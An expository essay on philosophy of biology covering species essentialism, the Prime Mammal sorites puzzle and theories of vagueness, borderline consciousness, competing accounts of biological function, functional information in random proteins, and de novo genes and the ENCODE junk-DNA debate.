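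Michael Devitt argues in *Defending Intrinsic Biological Essentialism* (2021) that a species has an essence that is at least partly an underlying property of its members, mostly a genetic one, because something has to explain why generalisations about the species are true. For example, polar bears have white fur. Their history explains how white fur became common, but not how a particular cub comes to grow it, which depends on something inside the cub.

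Abrams (2025), in *Biological Essentialism*, a review of Devitt's 2023 book, finds Devitt's essentialism more modest than the view Darwin's followers attacked. Devitt accepts that essences are partly historical, excludes microbes, and allows for vague boundaries and plenty of genetic variation within a species. He also distinguishes two easily confused questions: what makes a group a species rather than, say, a genus, and what makes an animal a member of one species rather than another. Darwin's remark about convenience answers only the first question. According to Devitt, the popular definition of a species as a group whose members can interbreed also answers only the first. South American *Heliconius erato* butterflies with very different wings count as one species because they can interbreed, but this does not explain what makes a butterfly *H. erato* rather than *H. melpomene*. Abrams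 replies that interbreeding can explain this if we start from some particular butterflies and ask which others can breed with them.

Abrams also raises two more serious objections. The first is that if whatever explains an organism's traits belongs to its essence, then the environment should belong too, because it often shapes those traits and does more than provide a background. Devitt does not explain why only internal causes count. The second is based on *developmental system drift*, in which a trait stays the same while the genes that produce it change. Most of the evidence comes from comparisons between related species, but biologists have also found some within single species. The genetic cause of a trait would then differ among members of a species, and Devitt does not allow an essence to be a list of alternatives.

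Devitt welcomed the discovery that African elephants, once thought to be one species, form two genetically distinct ones. He could try to divide other species in the same way, but biologists do not split a species whenever they find that two sets of genes produce the same trait. Drift therefore looks like a problem for his view, whether or not species have sharp boundaries. Devitt's critics have shifted from Hull's argument to the one Sober thought they should have been making, which is about explanation.

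### Was pre-Darwinian biology essentialist?

Historians have also questioned whether essentialism was dominant before Darwin. In *Michael Devitt's Biological Essentialism*, Wilkins (2023) calls the usual story a fairy tale, in which an "essence monster" held back biology until Darwin killed it. Some of the evidence supports Wilkins. In 1686 the naturalist John Ray identified plant species by the features that persisted when the plants grew from seed, a test that relies on descent. William Whewell, a philosopher of science whom Darwin read, held that naturalists form a group around a typical example and do not need a definition to mark its boundary. The historian Mary Winsor has argued that many naturalists worked this way in practice.

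Many of these naturalists believed that species were fixed. But a person can believe that God created each species separately, and that none has changed since, without believing that the members of a species share a defining property. Even Aristotle may not have been an essentialist about species. In "Aristotle's Biology Was Not Essentialist" (1980), the classicist David Balme argued that for Aristotle an embryo develops towards the likeness of its parents rather than towards the form of a species. If Balme was right, Sober's natural state model fits Quetelet better than it fits Aristotle.

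This weakens Mayr's claim, repeated by Dawkins, that essentialism delayed the discovery of evolution. It matters less to the philosophical question, because a mistaken way of explaining variation is still mistaken even if most naturalists never relied on it.

### From species to function, life and meaning

Sober's point about vagueness applies well beyond species. If chemists one day made a complete series of proto-cells, with no obvious gap between an inert mixture and something like a bacterium, that would be a reason to think that life's essence, if it has one, has a vague boundary. It would not by itself show that life has no essence. Showing that would require an argument that no single property explains what living things are like. Perhaps metabolism and heredity arose separately and now occur together only because each helps to maintain the other, in which case life would be closer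 to one of Boyd's clusters.

The argument from history is harder to apply to life and function than to species. "Tiger" names one branch of one family tree, but an organism on another planet would be alive whatever its ancestry, so life might have an inner essence even if no species does. Function is a mixed case because, on the selected-effect account, what a heart is for depends on its ancestry, but parts in unrelated lineages can all have functions.

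Sober's attack on the natural state model is a particular problem for the concept of function. A doctor who says that a heart is failing seems to be comparing it with a proper heart, much as Aristotle compared the two-headed calf with a proper calf. If biology has no types, the doctor's standard must have another source. On the selected-effect account, that source is the past, and a heart fails when it does not do what earlier hearts were selected for doing. This standard does not depend on what is typical now, so it would still apply if a disease left most living hearts unable to pump.

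As for meaning, Dennett's "sorta" cases don't settle whether a single property explains why some states are about things. Teleosemantics proposes such a property, which depends on function. This property is close to an essence for meaning, yet the theory is thoroughly Darwinian. David Papineau and Karen Neander, two of its leading defenders, contributed chapters on it to the volume in which Dennett announced the demise of essentialism.

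## Does gradual change rule out a sharp boundary?

Even if no essence makes an animal a mammal, there may still have been a first mammal. Sanford (1975), in *Infinity and vagueness*, examined a family of arguments about infinite series, and Dennett later made one of them famous as the Prime Mammal. It seems to prove that there have never been any mammals at all. Pollack, in a blog post, quotes Dennett's version from the book *Freedom Evolves*, which runs roughly as follows:

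1. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother.
2. If there have been any mammals, there have been only finitely many.
3. But if there has been even one, then by (1) there have been infinitely many, which contradicts (2).
4. So there have never been any mammals.

The conclusion is absurd, so the argument must contain a mistake. The second line is true, because the Earth has not existed long enough for infinitely many animals to have lived. The third follows from the first. A cow's mother was a mammal, whose own mother was a mammal, and so on, and the series cannot loop back because no animal is her own ancestor. That leaves the first line, which is hard to fault. To refute it, we would need a mammal whose mother was not a mammal, but every mother in the line resembled her daughter about as closely as cows resemble their calves.

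Sanford argued that a general statement can fail to be true even though it has no clear counterexample. Vagueness would then allow a finite series to have no definite first member. Sanford considered whether there might have been finitely many hours but no first hour.

### From mammals to heaps

The puzzle is a version of the much older *sorites* paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap and usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains are not a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the paradox needs a word that is true at one end of a series and false at the other, an ordering relevant to that word, and neighbours that differ very little.

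A cow alive today descends through a line of mothers from an egg-laying animal that lived some 320 million years ago and was also an ancestor of lizards. That line meets all these conditions. The first premise of the Prime Mammal, that every mammal has a mammal for a mother, is another form of the premise about single grains. It implies that a mother who is not a mammal never has a daughter who is. We can therefore start from the ancient animal, which was not a mammal, and prove that the cow is not one either, or start from the cow and prove that the ancient animal was a mammal.

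We therefore have to reject the premise, but doing so seems to commit us to a first mammal. If we number the animals in order, starting with the ancient one as animal 1, some of the numbers belong to mammals, and any non-empty set of positive whole numbers has a smallest member. The animal with the smallest of these numbers was a mammal, and her mother, one number earlier, was not. Philosophers call this argument the *line-drawing* form of the sorites. Its only premises are that the ancient animal was not a mammal and that the cow is. Anyone who insists, as Dawkins does about *Homo*, that no mother ever bore a child of a different kind has to find a fault in the argument.

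An article in Inference (2016) argues that people are mammals because they descend from the most recent common ancestor of all mammals, and that hair and milk only help us to recognise mammals. If we take this to mean all living mammals, and trace their descent through mothers to a single female, the boundary is exact. But it excludes her sister, although the two may have been as alike as any sisters. If the ancestor was instead a whole population, it may be unclear which animals belonged to it. The definition is useful for classifying, but the exact version is a cutoff, and it does not show that "mammal" had this boundary all along.

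### Was there a first mammal?

*Epistemicists* accept the line-drawing proof. They think there was a first mammal and that vagueness is only our ignorance of which animal it was. Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of this view, argues that nobody could find out. Suppose a palaeontologist with a perfect record of the line correctly judges the first mammal to be a mammal. The palaeontologist would have said the same of the animal's almost identical mother and been wrong, so the correct judgement was lucky and doesn't count as knowledge. Knowledge needs a *margin for error*, so we can know that an animal is a mammal only if animals very like it are mammals too.

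Williamson thinks the way people use a vague word fixes where the line falls, but the connection is too complicated for anyone to work out, much as nobody can forecast the weather a year ahead. Epistemicists can use this to answer Dennett, who denies that secret facts settle where a species begins. In a passage that Philosophy News quotes, he argues that we are "looking right at the places where the joints would have to be". An epistemicist can agree that the animals have no hidden joint, and reply that the unknown fact is where our use of the word draws the line.

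Even so, it is hard to believe that our loose use of "mammal" picks out one animal among many millions as the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports an objection from Hartry Field, who denies that a rational person could fear having just passed the threshold of old age, though the fear ought to make sense if there were such a threshold. Epistemicists reply that if you bet against each animal in turn being the first mammal, and won every time, the lineage would never have got from non-mammals to mammals. But this assumes that the change had to happen at one particular animal, which their opponents deny.

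Failing to find a sharp boundary is weaker evidence against one than it may seem. Baumgaertner's *Vagueness Intuitions and the Mobility of Cognitive Sortals* describes a simple system for classifying people as middle-aged. It stores the ages 40, 47 and 50 and accepts anyone no more than five years outside that range, so it accepts ages from 35 to 55. It also stores each new case it accepts, so accepting someone aged 53 moves its upper limit to 58. The limit is sharp at every moment, but looking for it can move it, and Baumgaertner proves that such a system can locate its own boundaries only to a limited precision. If people classify in a similar way, we would fail to find sharp boundaries even if our concepts had them, though this doesn't show that they do.

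*Supervaluationists* think that neither our use of "mammal" nor any hidden fact decides where its boundary lies. The word could be given many exact definitions that classify every clear case correctly. One might be based on milk production and another on the bones of the jaw. On this view, a sentence is true if it is true under all of these definitions, false if it is false under all of them, and otherwise neither. Under each definition some animal is the first mammal, so "there was a first mammal" is true. But it is not the same animal under every definition, so no animal is determinately the first.

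Supervaluationists hold that there was a first mammal, although it is not true of any particular animal that it was the first. Debts can work the same way. A farmer who promises a neighbour one of her calves owes him a calf, although there is no particular calf that she owes him. Critics still find it evasive to say that there was a first mammal and then add that one does not mean there was really a sharp line. If it is true that some animal did something, we normally expect there to be a particular animal that did it. Supervaluationists also have to accept as true that a borderline animal either was or was not a mammal, even though neither alternative is true.

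*Degree theorists* allow sentences to be partly true. Suppose, for simplicity, that the doubtful part of the line is 1,000 generations long. It is wholly false that animal 0 is a mammal and wholly true that animal 1,000 is, and each generation in between adds 0.001. So "animal 600 is a mammal" is true to degree 0.600, and the same sentence about her mother is true to degree 0.599. A standard rule, due to the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, makes a conditional wholly true unless the second part is less true than the first, in which case the conditional loses the difference:

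truth of "if A, then B" = 1 − (truth of A − truth of B)

"If animal 600 is a mammal, so is her mother" is therefore true to degree 1 − 0.001, or 0.999. So is every other conditional in the chain. But each time we use one to take a step back, we can lose 0.001 of truth. After 500 steps we have reached a sentence that is half true, and after 1,000 steps we have reached "animal 0 is a mammal", which is wholly false. (Multiplying 0.999 by itself 1,000 times gives about 0.37, but that is a rule for independent probabilities and not for degrees of truth.)

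The calculation explains why the first premise of the Prime Mammal argument is so tempting. A general statement is as true as its least true instance, so "every mammal has a mammal for a mother" is true to degree 0.999. More oddly, "there was a first mammal" is half true. On the usual rule, a sentence with "and" is as true as its less true half. "Animal 500 is a mammal" is true to degree 0.5 and "her mother is not a mammal" to degree 0.501, so the two together are true to degree 0.5, and no other animal gives a higher degree. The same rule makes "animal 500 is a mammal and is not a mammal" half true, and many philosophers think a contradiction should be less true than that. It is also unclear what would make 0.600 the right number for any animal.

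None of these theories makes it plainly false that there was a first mammal, and neither does switching to intuitionistic logic. Some mathematicians developed this logic because they distrusted proofs that something exists that give no example of it. It blocks the proof of a sharp boundary, because it does not let us infer that some mammal had a non-mammal mother from the mere fact that it is false that every mammal had a mammal mother. But an intuitionist cannot deny that there was a first mammal, because the denial leads step by step back to the absurd result that animal 0 was a mammal. An intuitionist can only decline to say whether there was one. People who state flatly that there was no first mammal, or no first living thing, are committing themselves to more than they may realise.

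### Where does the borderline begin?

The last animal in the chain of 1,000 is the first that is wholly a mammal, since her mother, at 0.999, is not quite one. But a first complete mammal is no easier to believe in than a first mammal. Supervaluationists have the same trouble, because their view implies that some animal is the first to count as a mammal on every way of making the word exact. Philosophers call this problem *higher-order vagueness*. The borderline zone between the clear cases and the clear non-cases seems to have no clear edges either, just as it is hard to say when twilight begins.

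Wright (2010), in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, quotes an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett. No definite line separates hills from mountains, so suppose we introduce the word "eminence" for whatever is neither definitely a hill nor definitely a mountain. Some things would still be neither definitely hills nor definitely eminences. Names such as "proto-cell" and "pre-Darwinian life" are useful to origin-of-life researchers, but they likewise replace one unclear border with two.

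Sainsbury (1990) concludes in *Concepts Without Boundaries* that vague concepts do not divide things into groups, whether two, three or infinitely many. If one more heartbeat cannot end someone's childhood, it also cannot end the period when they are definitely a child. Adding further divisions does not help, because "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". Sainsbury's model is the colour spectrum, where red, yellow and green stand out as different bands though no lines separate them. Vague concepts work like magnetic poles, in that some things cluster firmly at one pole, some at another, and some at neither.

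Wright regards higher-order vagueness, the existence of borderline cases of borderline cases, as an illusion. Doubters point out that ordinary speakers never discuss such cases. Defenders of higher-order vagueness reply that people seldom say "I know that I know that I know" either, though it makes sense. The dispute matters least to epistemicists, who can treat the edge of the borderline zone as another sharp line that nobody can find.

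### Gradual change and real differences

Philosophers can agree about every animal in the lineage leading to mammals and still disagree about vagueness, so gradual change alone does not show that there was no first mammal. That conclusion also depends on a theory of vagueness, and every existing theory requires giving up part of either logic or common sense.

It is equally wrong to infer that two things do not differ because no sharp line separates them. Some people argue that because no single step turned chemistry into life, a bacterium is not really alive. Others argue that molecules must already be slightly alive. Both arguments use sorites reasoning, in opposite directions. Yellow differs from green whether or not there is a point where one ends and the other starts, and a cow differs from her remote egg-laying ancestor in ways that matter for dairy farming. A blurred boundary does not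 even rule out an essence, as Sober argued about chemical elements.

Pollack applies the Prime Mammal argument to meaning and concludes that insisting on a boundary in the history of intentionality is the same mistake. This is partly right. The fact that some things have meaning and their remote ancestors did not does not show that there was an identifiable first meaning. But believing in an unknowable boundary is not obviously a mistake, and the comparison with mammals assumes that "meaningful" can have borderline cases. Some terms cannot, such as "exactly four", which does not apply to 3.999 even though 3.999 is close to four.

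### The case of consciousness

Philosophers have debated this question most fully in the case of consciousness. A creature is conscious, in the relevant sense, if there is something it is like to be that creature, as there is something it is like to feel a pinch. It is often hard to tell whether an animal is conscious. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* gives the example of earthworms, which move about purposefully but have rudimentary nervous systems. The review then raises the question of whether consciousness itself is indeterminate or whether we just cannot always tell which animals have it.

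Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, defends the view that consciousness has no borderline cases. Simon compares consciousness to a light, which can be bright or dim but is on if it glows at all. It feels like something to be half asleep, so being half asleep is not a borderline case.

Michael Antony had earlier turned this intuition into an argument. He thought that anyone who fully understands a vague concept can imagine a series running from clear non-cases to clear cases by small changes in some feature. For baldness, that feature is the amount of hair. Consciousness seems to have no such feature. It can't be having a point of view, because anything that has one is already conscious. It can't be brain structure either, because our concept of consciousness leaves open whether consciousness depends on the brain.

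Simon's argument starts from the principle that every borderline case has a description that would let any competent speaker see why it is borderline. For example, if we learn that a man is five foot ten, we can see why it is unclear whether he is tall. Simon then appeals to *zombies*, imaginary creatures that are physically just like us but have no experience. If we can conceive of zombies, no physical description of a snail could show that it was borderline conscious, because we could conceive of a snail that fitted the description but had no experience. Describing a sound that fades until the listener is no longer sure of hearing it would not show a borderline case either, because the experience could still stop at an exact moment.

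In *Borderline consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2023) argues the opposite, that consciousness has borderline cases, by eliminating the alternatives. These are that nothing is conscious, that everything is, or that a sharp line separates conscious creatures from the rest. Most people reject the first two. Against a sharp line, Schwitzgebel points out that most scientific theories base consciousness on something that comes in degrees. On global workspace theories, for instance, a state is conscious when its information is available widely enough across the brain, and nothing in these theories suggests exactly how wide is enough.

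Consciousness might still appear suddenly during gradual change, just as a wooden beam bends a little under each added weight and then snaps. But when a beam snaps, many of its properties change together. Schwitzgebel finds no evidence that memory, attention and behaviour always jump together as people fall asleep or wake, as a fetus develops, or as we compare simpler animals with more complex ones. If consciousness alone jumped while everything else changed slowly, the jump would hardly affect what anyone did.

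If the first conscious creature had only the smallest possible amount of consciousness, which Schwitzgebel calls a "luminous penny", it is hard to say which creature that could be. Lizards have complex eyesight, so it would be strange if a lizard experienced only one grey dot. The same reasoning applies to ants and snails, and if we keep looking for a simple enough creature, we end up close to saying that everything is conscious.

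Schwitzgebel thinks that people who find borderline consciousness inconceivable are trying to imagine what a borderline state would be like, which is incoherent because there is nothing that such a state is determinately like. It is like looking for borderline bald men through a filter that shows only men who are definitely bald. Our concepts can also mislead us about which boundaries are sharp. Schwitzgebel suggests that people in 1500 might have thought that gold shaded into lead and that being alive was all-or-nothing, when the truth is nearer the reverse.

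This is a good answer to Antony and Simon because it explains why borderline consciousness would seem impossible even if it were common. But it doesn't prove that consciousness is vague. That conclusion depends on the premise that consciousness arises from physical or functional processes that come in degrees, and Schwitzgebel acknowledges that someone convinced borderline cases are impossible could reject this premise instead. Simon likewise sees the argument against borderline cases as a challenge to materialism. Michael Tye has tried to accommodate both views by proposing that all matter has a sharp, basic ingredient of consciousness, but that is a large assumption to make to preserve an intuition.

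### Are life, function and meaning all-or-nothing?

The arguments against borderline cases of consciousness have little force when applied to life. Life passes Simon's test, because we can describe a droplet that takes in food and grows but cannot reproduce, and anyone who understands "alive" can see why it is hard to classify. Few people today can conceive of an exact physical copy of a living bacterium that is not alive. There could be borderline cases of life even though every organism we normally meet seems completely alive, and a bacterium seems no closer to the borderline than a tree. Schwitzgebel points out that cars and buses are equally clear examples of vehicles, yet a piece of cardboard used as a sled is a borderline one.

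"Alive" may also be unclear for a reason unrelated to degree. David Papineau imagines a traditional Inuit word for whale oil when traders introduced a petroleum product that looked and worked the same. There may be no answer to whether the word applied to the new product, because nobody had needed to decide whether it meant a substance from whales or anything that did the same job. Similarly, the droplet may be hard to classify because nobody has had to decide whether "alive" means keeping oneself going or belonging to a line that evolves. If so, chemists could describe both properties fully without finding a boundary for the word.

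Functions can be borderline too, at least on the selected-effect account. Selection acts over generations, and early on it may be unclear whether a trait has spread because of what it does or by luck. Failure can then be borderline as well, although one might think a part has either broken or not. If it is unclear whether a receptor is yet for sensing light, it is just as unclear whether one that stops responding to light has broken or merely changed.

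It is harder to say whether meaning has a sharp boundary. If teleosemanticists are right that meaning depends on function, it can be borderline wherever function is. But John Searle, whom Schwitzgebel lists among those who reject borderline consciousness, also tied original intentionality to consciousness. On a view like Searle's, if consciousness began sharply, meaning could have too.

A state with a vague meaning still has a meaning, just as a dim light is still on, but this does not show that meaning has no borderline cases. Someone who imagines a speckled hen without imagining a definite number of speckles is still definitely imagining something. Likewise, if the only doubt about a light-sensitive cell at dusk is whether its state is about nightfall or depth, the state definitely means something. It is a borderline case of meaning only if it is also unclear whether the state is about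 anything at all.

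## When does a trait or molecule first have a function?

Consider again a mutation that makes a chemical receptor respond to light, this time in a larva whose relatives cannot sense light at all. When a shadow passes over her, she happens to swim away, a predator misses her, and she leaves more offspring than her sisters. Theories of function differ on what makes an effect a function, so they also differ on whether her receptor already has the function of sensing light.

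### Functions from history

The most popular theories look to a part's past. Bourgeois (2014), in *Purpose and Design in Organisms and Artifacts*, reports something close to a consensus in their favour, while arguing that they are deeply flawed. The philosopher Larry Wright gave the first developed version in the 1970s. For Wright, the function of X is Z if and only if:

1. Z results from X's being there, and
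2. X is there because it does Z.

Taken literally, Wright's formula makes sensing light the function of the larva's receptor after one escape, even though the receptor arose from a copying error and sensing light does not seem to be its function. Once the receptor has saved the larva's life, it is still there the next day partly because it senses light, which is enough to meet the second condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stranger case that also meets this condition. A man grips an electrified pole and cannot let go because of the current running through him. His grip persists because it lets the current through, but that is not its function. Wright later added that the effect must be beneficial, which excludes the grip but arguably not the receptor.

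Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander tied functions more closely to natural selection. In 1991, Neander defined a part's function as whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors reproduce and caused selection to favour the genes behind the part. Her definition drops Wright's first condition, which is hard to reconcile with malfunction because a stopped heart does not pump.

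The larva has no ancestors with a light-sensitive receptor, so on Neander's definition sensing light is not a function of her receptor, however often it saves her. The receptor does have the function of detecting a chemical, because selection favoured her ancestors' receptors for doing that. If hers no longer detects the chemical, it is malfunctioning even while it keeps her alive. Cases like this should be common, since evolution mostly modifies parts that already do something.

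Denying that the larva's receptor has a function sounds perverse, but there is a reason to do so. Her sisters cannot sense light, and they have no defect. If her receptor stopped responding to light, she would be as blind as they are, so it is hard to see why she would have a defect. Defenders of the theory can call the receptor useful and reserve the word "function" for effects that explain why a part exists. They also have to deny functions to the organs of Swampman, an imaginary body assembled by chance, which many people find harder to accept.

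Functions can also end. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors for flight, but a penguin's flippers are not for flying. Neander and Alex Rosenberg proposed tracing the line of inheritance from forelimb to flipper and dividing it where selection for flight started and stopped. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in the 1990s that only recent selection fixes a part's function. A trait can remain under selection long after every member of a species has it, because selection keeps removing harmful mutations. If no such mutations occur for a while, there is nothing to select. Peter Schwartz suggested that the trait keeps its function during that time if it is still useful.

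The recent-history version does not give the first larva's receptor a new function either. Under this version, her distant descendants' receptors can lose the old function, though "recent" has no exact cutoff.

### Functions from present effects

Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system containing it. To explain how the larva avoids predators, a biologist might describe the receptor's response to shade, the signal it sends and the beating hairs that move her. The receptor has a function in that explanation from the first day. Even if the mutation were harmful and made her swim towards predators, the receptor would have a function in explaining how she was eaten.

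Critics think this account counts too many effects as functions. *On causal roles and selected effects* gives the example of the repeated DNA sequences that lead to Huntington's disease, where few people would say that causing the disease is their function. Cummins tried to limit functions to systems with the right kind of organisation, but Bourgeois argues that almost any effect in a slightly complex system would still qualify. Cummins's account also leaves out failure, since under it a stopped heart simply contributes nothing to circulation.

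In 1987, John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed a narrower theory, in which a part's function is the effect by which it tends to help its bearer survive and reproduce, whatever the part's history. The larva's receptor therefore has a function at once, while a receptor that led the larva to predators would have none. *Biological Teleology, Reductionism, and Verbal Disputes* notes that this theory has never been nearly as popular as the historical one.

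*Organisational* accounts also base function on what a part does now, but they require a loop. Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno argued in 2009 that a part has a function if it helps to maintain a system that in turn produces and maintains the part. The larva's body builds and repairs the receptor, so the receptor has a function as soon as it starts helping to maintain her body. The system must also have different parts that do different things. A candle flame keeps itself going by drawing up and vaporising wax, but it has no such parts.

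Reproduction is a problem for this view because sperm do little to maintain the animal that makes them. Defenders therefore have to treat parent and offspring as stages of one longer-lived system. If selection creates functions, no molecule could have had one before heredity existed in some form. On an organisational account, however, the membrane of a proto-cell that could not yet reproduce could already have had the function of holding its contents together, provided the contents helped renew the membrane.

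### How much selection is enough?

On the selected-effect account, we can ask when the receptors of the larva's descendants acquired their new function. Suppose that the animals reproduce asexually and that carriers of the mutation leave 1% more offspring than the others. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane showed in the 1920s that a new mutation with a small advantage *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of establishing itself, here 2%. In the other 98% of cases the line dies out by chance, and the useful effect never becomes a function.

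If the mutation does spread, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of about 1.01 in each generation. Going from one animal in 10,000 to half the population then takes about 930 generations:

(1/9,999) × 1.01ᵗ = 1, so t ≈ 926

It is hard to pick one of these generations as the start of the function. Selection is a tendency for carriers to do better because of the trait, and in one family this is hard to distinguish from luck, so one round of selection may not be enough to say that the larva's own daughters have receptors for sensing light. Waiting until the whole population has the mutation, when biologists call it *fixed*, is too strict. Many adults can digest milk because of mutations that keep an enzyme active after childhood, and natural selection has strongly favoured these mutations in some populations. Billions of people lack them, yet the enzyme surely has a function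 in the adults who make it. Any number of generations in between would be an arbitrary cutoff.

The lack of an exact number is only a minor problem for the theory. A function explains why a part is there, and this explanation can become stronger gradually. Sensing light explains nothing about why the first larva had her receptor, but after 930 generations it explains most of why half the population has one. As Sober argued about essences, a property can explain something even if its boundary is vague.

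Some theorists would allow functions to start sooner. Justin Garson has argued that selection doesn't have to involve reproduction, because things can also compete to be retained, as connections between nerve cells do. On this view, a function could begin within one animal's life.

A more serious complaint is that the theory treats identical receptors differently. The larva's receptor and that of a descendant 900 generations later may be the same molecule doing the same thing, but under the theory only the later one has the function of sensing light. Defenders can reply that many categories depend on history. Species do, for example, if descent is what makes an animal a wolf.

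The disagreement over the larva is partly about words, since all sides accept that her receptor arose by accident, that it helped her and that selection had not yet acted on it. *Biological Teleology, Reductionism, and Verbal Disputes* makes a similar point about whether natural selection produces real or only apparent purposes. But the theories also differ on whether a useless part can count as having failed, and doctors and biologists rely on the answer.

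### Measuring performance

A molecule can also do a task well or badly, and this difference is easier to measure. In 2003 Jack Szostak proposed a quantity called *functional information*, which he developed with the mineralogist Robert Hazen and others in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007). It depends on how rare it is for a sequence to do a task at least as well as some chosen level, E:

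I(E) = −log₂ F(E)

F(E) is the fraction of all possible sequences that perform at level E or better. Functional information is zero if every sequence reaches that level, and it rises by one bit each time the fraction halves.

The paper illustrates this with ten-letter messages that would bring a fire engine to the right street, such as MAINSTFIRE. Perhaps 1,000 of the 26¹⁰ (about 141 trillion) possible strings would work, counting some misspellings. That comes to 37 bits, although the paper gives 36.

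In *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, Keefe and Szostak (2001) looked for proteins that bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They made about six trillion proteins, each a random chain of 80 amino acids attached to the RNA that encoded it. They kept the proteins that stuck to ATP, copied their RNA to make more, and repeated the process. *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* (Brem, 2001) reports that 6.2% of the proteins bound ATP after eight rounds. The proteins that bound ATP belonged to four groups that resembled neither one another nor any known natural protein.

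Szostak later put the frequency of such proteins at about one in 10¹¹, adding that "getting function from randomness is hard", according to ASBMB's *Close to a miracle*. This gives:

I = −log₂(10⁻¹¹) = 11 × log₂ 10 ≈ 36.5 bits

The estimate of one in 10¹¹, or 36.5 bits, is rough. Four successes in six trillion would be one in 1.5 trillion, or 40.4 bits. A frequency of one in 10¹¹ implies that the original mixture contained about 60 binders and that the procedure lost most of them. Brem also notes that the early proteins seem to have used their attached RNA to help them bind, so the estimate may overstate what the protein chains can do alone. Even so, 36.5 bits is small compared with the roughly 346 bits needed to specify one particular chain of 80 amino acids.

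Other tasks are much easier. The 2026 review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* reports that about 10% of short random DNA sequences work in the bacterium *E. coli* as *promoters*, sites where the cell starts copying DNA into RNA. That frequency corresponds to 3.3 bits. By contrast, *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* estimates that some RNA molecules that speed up reactions occur about once in 10¹² or 10¹³ random sequences, which corresponds to 40 to 43 bits.

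These numbers are defined only for a chosen task and level of performance. A protein with 36.5 bits for binding ATP may have none for binding something else. For RNA that binds GTP, a relative of ATP, binding ten times as tightly takes about ten more bits, because sequences that bind that well are about 1,000 times rarer.

Performance also doesn't always improve smoothly as sequences become rarer. In the 2007 paper, researchers tested ten million random programs in Avida, a simulated world of self-copying computer programs, and counted how often each carried out a simple logical operation. The number of programs reaching a given count mostly fell steadily as the count rose, but dropped suddenly just above 48 and again above 58. The researchers attributed these drops to several unrelated ways of doing the task, each with its own upper limit. They saw hints of similar drops in the RNA data,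 but had too few molecules to be sure.

Functional information measures how rare a level of performance is, so it cannot be used to determine when something first has a function in the selected-effect sense. The 2007 paper applies it even to ripples in sand, whose "function" is to dissipate the energy of flowing water, and one could also calculate it for the noise a heart makes. A part can have a function without performing it, as a stopped heart does, and the first larva's receptor may sense light very well before that is its function.

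### Genes that begin as noise

Genes can arise *de novo*, from DNA that did not previously code for a protein, so the larva's case has many real counterparts. Biologists once assumed that new genes came almost entirely from old ones, usually through accidental duplication.

Biologists originally looked for yeast genes among *open reading frames*, stretches of DNA with a start signal and a stop signal that a cell could in principle translate into a protein. They treated those of at least 300 letters as likely genes and shorter ones as chance sequences. Carvunis, Rolland and colleagues (2012), in *Proto-genes and de novo gene birth*, proposed replacing this cutoff with a continuum. They estimated the age of each reading frame from how many related species shared it. On average, older ones were longer and more active, and their proteins had a more typical composition.

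They then searched about 108,000 short reading frames outside known genes and found good evidence that yeast translates 1,139 of them. They added 752 young, poorly understood sequences already listed as genes, for a total of 1,891 candidate *proto-genes*, which have features between those of genes and non-genes.

Carvunis and colleagues looked for selection by comparing eight strains of yeast. If mutations that change a protein are rarer than those that leave it the same, selection has probably been removing the harmful ones. They found this pattern in about 3% of the 1,139 short sequences and in 9% to 25% of the young listed genes, depending on the genes' age. On the selected-effect account, the sequences with this pattern probably have functions, and most of the rest are active but have no function.

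The work supports a continuum, but it still used cutoffs. Carvunis and colleagues counted a sequence as translated only if the evidence covered at least half its length, and they returned to the 300-letter rule to pick out 25 young sequences as definite genes. A smooth average also doesn't show that any one gene passed through every stage. *Promoter recruitment drives the emergence of proto-genes in a long-term evolution experiment* (uz-Zaman, D'Alton and colleagues, 2024) reports proto-genes forming in *E. coli* that biologists had bred in the lab for tens of thousands of generations. A single mutation can switch on a silent stretch of DNA by bringing a promoter to it, so a sequence can become active abruptly even if it acquires a function gradually.

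In *De Novo Genes*, Casola, Luria and colleagues (2025) describe the same boundary problem in reconstructed ancestors. Researchers may say that a gene did not yet exist if the ancestral reading frame was half as long as the modern one, but that it did if the frame was 70% as long, a distinction Casola and colleagues find hard to justify. *De Novo Gene Emergence* says that a proto-gene becomes a gene once selection has fixed it in the species, but that it is difficult to tell when this has happened.

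Casola and colleagues cite work suggesting that yeast consistently translates thousands of sequences found in no other species. Deleting some of these affects the cell, yet most show no trace of selection. They may be like the larva's receptor, useful now but without a history of selection. But statistical tests for selection are weak on such short sequences, so some may have been selected without the tests detecting it. In a cleaner case, an experiment showed that an artificial sequence could protect bacteria from a toxin. The first cell it rescued benefited before selection had favoured the sequence. The sequence therefore had a function at once on Bigelow and Pargetter's theory, but not on Neander's.

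According to *mGem*, large screens have found thousands of random chains of 50 amino acids that change some trait of the organism. Most of these effects seem harmful, and a biologist who counted every effect as a function would have to count the harmful ones too.

### How much of the human genome has a function?

In 2012 the ENCODE project, an effort to catalogue the working parts of the human genome, announced that 80.4% of the genome was functional. Only about 2% codes for proteins, and many biologists had long regarded most of the rest as "junk". ENCODE's researchers counted DNA as functional if it showed any of several kinds of biochemical activity, such as being copied into RNA.

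Critics who defined function by selection got much lower figures. Dan Graur estimated that 75% to 90% of the genome is junk, according to *Small Open Reading Frames*. In 2014 Chris Rands and colleagues compared human DNA with that of other mammals and estimated that selection was preserving only 8.2% of it. This figure does not directly contradict ENCODE's 80%, because the two measure different things. Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues (2014) argue in *Distinguishing between "Function" and "Effect" in Genome Biology* that all structures in the genome have effects but only some have functions. *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* compares ENCODE's approach to saying that a car's bonnet has the function of injuring pedestrians.

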